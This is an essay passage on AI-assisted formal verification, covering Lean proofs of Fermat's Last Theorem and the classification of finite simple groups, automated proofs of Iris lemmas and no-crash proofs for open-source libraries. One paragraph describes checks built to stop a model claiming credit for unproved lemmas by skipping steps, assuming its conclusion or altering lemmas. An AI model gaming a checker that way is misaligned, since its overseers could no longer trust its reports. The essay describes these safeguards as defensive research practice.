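In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted that verified software would never achieve much. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, simplified it, taught it and used the result elsewhere, and that many published proofs fail along the way. The three expected nobody to read proofs that programs are correct, which are long and dull, so such proofs would never earn that trust. They also pointed out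 that a small change to a program can invalidate its proof, and that no formal argument can show that a specification captures what people wanted.

Their argument about readers no longer holds up well. A proof checker is a small program that examines every step, however tedious, so people can scrutinize the checker instead of each proof. Langley takes the view opposite to theirs, that the contents of a proof hardly matter once the statement is right. Their argument about changes to programs held up for decades, and such changes are one reason the seL4 proofs took so much work. Langley expects these changes to matter less now that machines can redo the proofs.

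Their point about specifications still holds, and the best illustration comes from mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, discusses a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The theorem's original proof fills thousands of pages. Merely stating the theorem in Lean takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI, and a community of readers is still needed to check these, though no longer to check the proof. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly was that the system had managed to prove it.

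### Eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in August 2026. Andrew Wiles had first proved it in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote none of the mathematics. In eleven days, the agents proved 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean, building on existing libraries. The finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checkers accepted it.

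The agents had trouble predicting their own speed. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major component, but they finished it that evening. They usually checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, which exposed several false ones.

The theorem was already known to be true, so the agents only had to translate its proof into a form that a computer can check. That translation used to be the slow part, and it made seL4 so expensive. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the result, but he declined to vouch for it until he had seen the code compile. His own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He later called the result an ["extraordinary autoformalization achievement"](Anthropic).

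### Proofs about software in weeks

Verifying software has become easier in the same way. In early 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* described a language model whose proofs of a theorem from seL4 kept failing even after several rounds of error messages. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reported a much better result on a different and very demanding project, Iris, which is a framework for proving that programs work correctly when several parts of them share memory at the same time. Kan, Kan and Ertel deleted the human proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, and Claude Opus 4.7 proved every one again.

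The model wrote a proof, and when a proof failed, a checker returned the exact point of failure and the model tried again, up to 30 times. It succeeded on the first attempt for 79% of the lemmas and never needed more than 28 retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time. An expert can spend hours or days on one difficult Iris lemma, and even at an hour each, the full set would take more than two years of full-time work. Earlier automatic systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material.

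Kan and colleagues also had to stop the model from getting credit for lemmas it had not proved. Their software rejected any proof that left a step unproved or assumed its own conclusion as an axiom, and checked that the model had not dropped or altered a lemma. People had already written the definitions and divided the work into lemmas that they knew to be provable. The experiment therefore did not test whether the model could do this work, which is a large part of verification.

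In October, Anthropic and a company called Theorem applied the approach to software that nobody had designed for proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries whose developers already used fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned those tests into theorems stating that the program finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. A proof of such a theorem covers every one of those inputs, of which a fuzz test tries only a tiny fraction.

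EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the attempt to write them exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Anthropic also published specifications for targets it could not prove.

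The guarantees depend on a model of the processor and of Linux, as seL4's depend on the processor's documentation. They also cover crashes but not wrong answers. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. That was possible because a precise standard already existed.

### What cheap proofs leave open

These results weaken the objection that proofs take too much work. AI is now helping with formal verification, as OpenAI had suggested it might. At least for software, there is less reason to share Google DeepMind's doubt that guarantees would be ready in time.

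Better AI provers help less with trained networks. An AI can find a short proof that people have missed, but not if every proof that a network is robust is astronomically long. A better prover also couldn't have fixed the classical generalization bounds, because the obstacles theorists found are themselves theorems. Better bounds need better assumptions about the data. An AI might find such assumptions, but finding them is a different task from proving what follows from them.

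Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but their example is fair. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalize a piece of the company's software and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The fixes were useful, but they did not show that the remaining code was correct, because nobody had decided what "correct" should mean for it.

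A small slip can make a specification wrong. Buzzard gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake gets noticed because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof passes every check. The Xena post found that for about 38 of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI had released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and in one case the code proved only a corollary.

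Anyone who doubts one of those 290 results can compare the code with the theorem printed in the paper, but there is no such text to compare with a proof that an AI will not deceive its users.
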